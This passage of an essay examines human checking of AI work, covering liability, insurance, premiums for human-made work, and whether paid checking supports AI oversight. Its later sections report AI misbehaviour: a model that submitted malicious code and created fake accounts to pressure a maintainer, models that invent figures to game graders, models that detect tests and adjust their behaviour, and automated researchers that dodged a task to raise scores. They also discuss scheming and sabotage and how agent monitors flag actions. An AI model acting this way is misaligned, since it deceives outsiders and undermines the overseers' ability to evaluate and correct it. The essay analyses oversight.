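Critics of human review say it often shifts blame without making anyone safer. In the medical journal The BMJ, Toro-Tobon gives the example of a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid and judges a cyst to be harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have a biopsy they don't need. To override it, the doctor has to document and justify the decision, and if the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

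Liability can give doctors a reason to stop using their own judgment. An unnecessary biopsy has few consequences for the doctor, while a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit, so a doctor who thought only about liability would order the biopsy even if cancer were very unlikely. Toro-Tobon concludes that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and often can't see how the AI reached its answer. Separately, trials of doctors working with AI give reason to doubt that they reliably catch its errors.

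*Your Boss Loves AI* (Torres, 2026) summarises a similar argument by the writer Cory Doctorow about work in general. A "centaur" is a person who uses a machine to do their own work better, such as a chess player who explores moves with a program. In a "reverse centaur", the machine does the work and the person has to catch its mistakes. Doctorow argues that such people take the blame for errors they couldn't have prevented, because they can't fully verify the output without redoing the work.

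This is true of only some work. Many people who checked web agents' work redid the task, whereas law students who reviewed default judgments worked faster with an assistant that cited the passages it relied on. Whether someone becomes a reverse centaur depends partly on the evidence the machine supplies and on how many cases the employer expects them to approve in an hour.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, this person absorbs the damage and protects the reputations of the system and its maker. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca don't fit this description, because they could have looked up the decisions before filing and chose not to. The thyroid specialist comes closer,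 since no quick look-up would settle whether the AI is right.

Liability gives checkers a reason to check well, because they bear some of the damage that would otherwise fall on the employer or the customer. But it works only if they have enough time, can get the information needed to judge the output, and can refuse to approve it without being punished.

Suppose a doctor has to approve 120 AI reports in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. If a sound check takes ten minutes, the doctor can do only 48. A higher penalty for missed errors won't give the doctor the 12 more hours needed to check the rest. It might lead the doctor to refuse the remaining 72 reports, but only if the hospital allows that. If it doesn't, the higher penalty makes the job riskier, and the hospital may have to pay more for the doctor's signature without getting a better check.

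The AI Act addresses part of this by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The requirement sets no minimum time for a check, and it is unclear whether "support" includes enough time. Employers' own targets may matter as much. In Glean's survey, 74 percent of workers whose employers measured only productivity admitted to careless or rule-breaking use of AI, compared with 64 percent of those whose employers also measured quality. These workplaces may differ in other ways, so measuring quality may not explain the gap.

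### If an insurer or developer takes the risk

A customer who wants compensation for mistakes may not need a professional. Few professionals could pay a large claim themselves, and many carry insurance for that reason. An insurer could cover the AI's work directly.

Suppose an AI prepares property transfers and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, and each mistake costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 per transfer, and an insurer that adds 40 percent for its costs and profit would charge $70. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour and spends 15 minutes checking each transfer costs $50 per transfer. If the lawyer catches half of the mistakes, the premium falls by $35, so the check isn't worth paying for. If the AI made ten times as many mistakes, the premium would be $700, and the same check would reduce it by $350.

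An insurer would therefore pay for a check only if it prevented enough losses. Checkers would again be paid for their skill rather than for taking responsibility, and demand for them would fall as the AI improved.

Insurers may be slow to offer such cover, because AI errors are often related. If mistakes are independent, 10,000 transfers produce one claim on average. If the AI misreads a new rule and gets all 10,000 wrong, the claims come to $5 billion. Having a lawyer sign each transfer doesn't remove this problem, because if the lawyers all overlook the same mistake, their own insurers face the same losses.

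Developers could also accept liability. Several already promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, though this is a much narrower promise than guaranteeing that the output is correct. Waymo's taxis have no driver to blame for a crash, so responsibility has to fall on a company or another road user. A developer that had to pay for its AI's mistakes would have a good reason to reduce them. It might hire people to audit samples or examine the kinds of cases where the AI fails most, but it would gain little by paying for a signature on each output.

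Insurers and developers can't replace everything a licensed person provides. A lawyer can lose the right to practise, a loss that insurance doesn't cover, and a judge can question the lawyer about what happened. If the law requires a licensed signature, a customer can't buy insurance instead. Demand for signatures could therefore outlast the need for the signers' skill, but that would depend on legislators and professional bodies continuing to require them.

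### Paying for a person's involvement

People may also pay more for work because a human did it, even when it is no better. McGurk and Khachaturov expect this premium to grow as AI makes ordinary work cheap. They cite studies in which people valued a product more when it was labeled "handmade", and valued identical work more when a label named a human author. Mandel and Imas ran auctions designed to reveal what people would really pay for art. They found that people valued it less if they believed AI was involved, and that even a little involvement lowered the value disproportionately.

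If a small contribution from AI removes most of the premium, as in that last result, a picture that AI made and a person approved won't earn it. The premium goes to people who do the work themselves. Van Linda, for example, stopped accepting clean-up jobs in late 2025, and says that clients unhappy with AI pictures have since come to him for hand-drawn ones.

The case for a premium is stronger where the person's attention is part of what the buyer wants. McGurk and Khachaturov give therapy, teaching and care as examples. A patient might also pay for a doctor to go through an AI's diagnosis with them, even if the doctor never changes it. The patient would then be paying for the conversation rather than the check. To measure a premium for checking itself, researchers would have to offer buyers the same AI work with and without human review and tell them the error rate is the same. The studies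 of art and handmade goods didn't include this comparison.

McGurk and Khachaturov predict that a higher price will itself make people want human work more, but they concede that this, their strongest prediction, still lacks systematic evidence. Cara, a website for artists that bans AI images, shows that some people want to keep human work separate, but not that buyers will keep paying more for it. McGurk and Khachaturov also warn that even a high premium for human work could support few livelihoods. When factories began making cheap goods in the industrial revolution, most craftsmen who competed with them earned less, and many eventually lost their trade.

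## Does paid checking also keep AI under human oversight?

A customer who pays for a check wants to know whether a piece of work is good enough to use. Someone overseeing an AI system instead has to find out whether it does what people intend, even where nobody has thought to look, and be able to correct or stop it if it doesn't. Good work is weak evidence that a system does what people intend, because a system with aims of its own could also have strong reasons to produce it.

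Suppose a company's software depends on a free code library that has a bug, and the company asks an AI agent to get the bug fixed. The volunteer who maintains the library accepts a correction, which passes every test, and the company's reviewer approves it. But the agent got it accepted by inventing several users who pestered the volunteer. The correction passed the product check even though people can't trust the agent. It deceived someone who was in its way, and it might do the same to its owner.

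Something similar has happened. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had no part in the tests. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt did no real-world harm. A careful reviewer might have noticed the malicious code, but the code in the invented case has nothing wrong with it.

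In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone judging a string theory textbook can work through its chapters or find out who wrote it and how. Most evaluation combines the two. An overseer needs to evaluate the process as well as the output, even though a customer can often rely on the output alone.

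### The hopeful argument

Paid checking could still serve oversight indirectly. Firms lose money when AI work is wrong, so they pay for checks, which builds up skills, tools and habits of review. If these also help people notice when an AI pursues something nobody wanted, firms are funding part of AI safety through their ordinary business. Carlsmith similarly argues that because AI work is hard to evaluate, automation is held up in many profitable fields, so companies can be expected to put a lot of effort into solving the problem, and safety researchers can use the results.

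Tools offer the strongest case that paid checking also supports oversight. A proof checker rejects an invalid step whether the AI made an honest mistake or planted it, so making proofs easier to produce helps with both checking work and overseeing AI, within the limits of what the specification covers. Records of an agent's steps let a client see where a figure came from and an overseer see what the agent did. Debate and critique could also serve both purposes, though results with human judges are mixed so far. There are signs that firms will pay for such tools. In a sponsor's message on the page of Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the trading firm Jane Street says it is hiring engineers for formal methods because coding agents have made these methods easier to apply and checking code more important.

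Skills are a weaker case. Someone who has spent years finding wrong figures in AI reports has learned to spot unintentional errors, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing an error that a system is trying to hide. The skills may not last either. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts write down what they know and their notes become training data for their replacements. Professionals who write grading criteria for AI developers are doing this.

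Habits could go either way. A doctor who has four minutes for each AI report gets a lot of practice at approving reports.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why his own argument is only partly reassuring. Mistakes in other fields may have lower stakes, so solutions that satisfy customers there could be too weak for safety. The solutions could also come too late, if AI speeds up AI research before it transforms the rest of science. In Patel's interview, Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives roughly a one in three chance that the current course leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. If that's right, a profession that needs a decade to mature won't be ready. Tools spread much faster than people gain experience, so a short timetable is another reason to expect more from tools.

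### What firms leave unchecked

Firms pay for checks only up to a point, because they pay to avoid their own losses and other people may bear the rest. Suppose an AI agent's plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 million of damage, and a $1,000 check would prevent half of such accidents. The check prevents $2,500 of damage on average, so it is worth making. But if the firm would bear only 20 percent of the damage, the check saves it only $500 on average, and it does better to skip the check. The firm will pay for the check only if it would bear more than 40 percent of the damage.

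Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. In their account, firms that deploy unverified agents keep the gains and spread the risk. The agents' output meets every measured target but misses what people actually wanted, so activity appears to grow while hidden problems pile up. Catalini and colleagues expect the pressure to increase. The first widely used AI products produced output that people could check in seconds, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code, so firms hardly had to choose between speed and checking. Longer tasks with higher stakes force them to choose, and the measurability gap in the model widens.

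Their remedies include liability rules that make firms bear more of the damage and public funding for the tools and data that checking requires. Liability should work reasonably well for the $5 million accident, but it works badly for the disasters that safety researchers worry about most, because a firm can't pay more than it has. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage bears at most 1 percent of the loss, even under the strictest liability. If people lost control of an AI system altogether, there might be nobody to sue or no court to hear the case. Commercial demand for checking is therefore weakest for these disasters, where oversight matters most.

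### Rewards for looking good

Developers also use people's verdicts to train models, and a poor check then does more harm than letting one mistake through. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described training on people's ratings, the method Christiano pioneered, as a temporary fix. It gives a model an incentive to score well, which isn't the same as helping, and models are learning to game the grading.

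This can happen without any bad intent on the model's part. Suppose a model can't find a figure that a report needs. If it admits this, graders approve the report 40 percent of the time. If it invents a plausible figure, graders catch the invention 30 percent of the time and approve the report the other 70 percent, so training makes the model invent figures more often. Admitting the gap would win approval more often only if graders caught over 60 percent of the inventions. The people who checked web agents' answers caught about half of the wrong ones, which wouldn't be enough.

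So it matters a great deal that paid graders are careful enough to push the model towards honesty, because careless ones teach it to mislead people like themselves. Even careful graders may only delay the problem, since a model whose crude inventions get caught could still learn subtler ones. According to Patel's summary of the interview, better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

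### Systems that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In another of the Toronto lectures, quoted in Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Christiano said that AI systems can realise they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

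This is much less of a problem for people who check products. A finished report doesn't change when someone decides to read it, so auditors who choose their sample after delivery get a fair picture of that batch. People overseeing AI can't always wait until a system has acted, because the worst actions might be impossible to undo. They have to test the system before anyone relies on it, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system could tell it was being tested.

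Developers therefore don't rely on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors put a model under stress to see whether it still behaves well. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Customers want some of this checking too. A bank that uses AI agents has its own reasons for wanting to know if one of them opens files it shouldn't. But the bank probably wouldn't pay to find out whether next year's model will behave differently when nothing suggests it is being tested.

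### Checking automated safety research

AI safety research is also work that AI can produce and someone has to check. Carlsmith argues for automating it because human researchers are slow and scarce, and they may not have enough time if AI accelerates the development of more capable systems. The goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and developers can only know they have reached it if somebody can evaluate the research.

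How hard that is depends on the kind of research. The easiest tasks have a single number to improve. Empirical alignment research, as Carlsmith calls it, is harder, but it resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. An example is an experiment on whether some training method makes models more honest. Conceptual research, such as an argument about why a far more capable system would stay safe, is harder still, because people have little besides their own reasoning to judge it by. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Reviewers also have some evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying, which is harder to get for an AI.

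Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else. This seems the right order, though it assumes that good methods for judging experiments also help with judging arguments. The plan is also harder to carry out if the AI is scheming, that is, hiding its aims to gain power, because it might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, according to *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

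Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, presents an experiment with the easiest kind of task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's result after the lessons − weak model's result) / (strong model's best possible result − weak model's result).

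If the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong one could get 80, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model actually gets 64.6 percent right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4. Each copy had somewhere to run experiments, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its ideas.

| Method | Where Anthropic tested it | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Best result of two human researchers in seven days | Chat tasks | 0.23 |
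| Claude's best method | Chat tasks | 0.97 |
| Claude's best method | Mathematics | 0.94 |
| Claude's best method | Coding | 0.47 |
| Claude's second-best method | Mathematics | 0.75 |
| Claude's second-best method | Coding | Made results worse |
| Claude's best method | Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems | No significant improvement |

The copies worked a combined 800 hours over five days, far more than two people can work in a week, and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, their lead over the human researchers is impressive even if the comparison isn't hour for hour. The last row is the most sobering, though Anthropic tried only one idea there and scored it in a simple way, so a better trial might go differently. But Anthropic also observed that the copies tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, so a high score in one setting doesn't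 guarantee a useful method.

Some copies also raised their scores by dodging the task. In one test, the strong model was supposed to learn to judge whether pieces of code were correct, but one copy ran the code and read off the answer. This would have satisfied a customer who only wanted to know which programs worked, but it was worthless to the researchers, who wanted a way to supervise models on work that no test can settle. They noticed this and similar cases and disqualified them.

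People at Anthropic also helped by giving each copy a different starting direction. Even vague directions made the group do much better than when all the copies started from the same place, but prescribing a detailed procedure made them do worse. The human work was choosing the problem, defining the score, varying the starting directions and catching the entries that broke the spirit of the task.

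Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and that any use of automated researchers requires people to inspect both results and methods. This inspection could cost more than the research itself. The announcement gives no figure for inspection time, but if it took 27 percent as long as the research, the ratio measured for office work, it would take 216 hours and cost $21,600 at $100 an hour. Anthropic chose this problem because it has one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. The experiment is good evidence that AI can search for methods when the score is sound, but it doesn't show who could tell a good conceptual argument from a persuasive one.

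### Auditors and evaluators

Governments can create demand for oversight where customers don't. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

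These auditors will oversee systems rather than approve products. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the controls should monitor models' alignment and make sure the models don't get into digital systems "in unexpected ways". But the companies hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason not to be too strict.

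In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a laboratory could watch how a company trains a model, which outsiders usually can't see, as well as what the finished model does.

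David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich laboratory such as Amodei's can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small rival can. But the objection is about who gains from the rules, and evaluators could protect Anthropic's market position and still discover dangerous behaviour. A law that applied only to the largest developers would meet part of the objection.

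This work probably needs few people compared with the number who check AI products, though how many is unclear. If each of the six companies needed 500 auditors and evaluators, which seems generous, that would be 3,000 people. Mercor alone claims ten times as many professionals on its platform each week. Auditors' work grows with the number of developers and new models, and only loosely with how much the models produce.

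Watching agents at work could take more people, because the work grows with output. AISI says one AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and the monitor flags one in 1,000 for a person to look at. At five minutes each, those 10,000 flags would take about 833 hours, a day's work for 104 people. A monitor that flagged one in 10,000 would need only about ten people, so improving the monitor cuts jobs, as it does in ordinary checking.

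More reviewers wouldn't necessarily make the oversight better. If ten of the day's actions are dangerous and all ten are among the 10,000 flagged, each of the 104 reviewers sees a dangerous one about once every ten working days, after dismissing nearly a thousand false alarms. Baggage screeners miss rare threats in similar conditions. A few investigators who can demand a company's training records and hold up a release may well protect the public better than a large staff clicking through alerts. The accord's published dates don't show whether the auditors will have that power.
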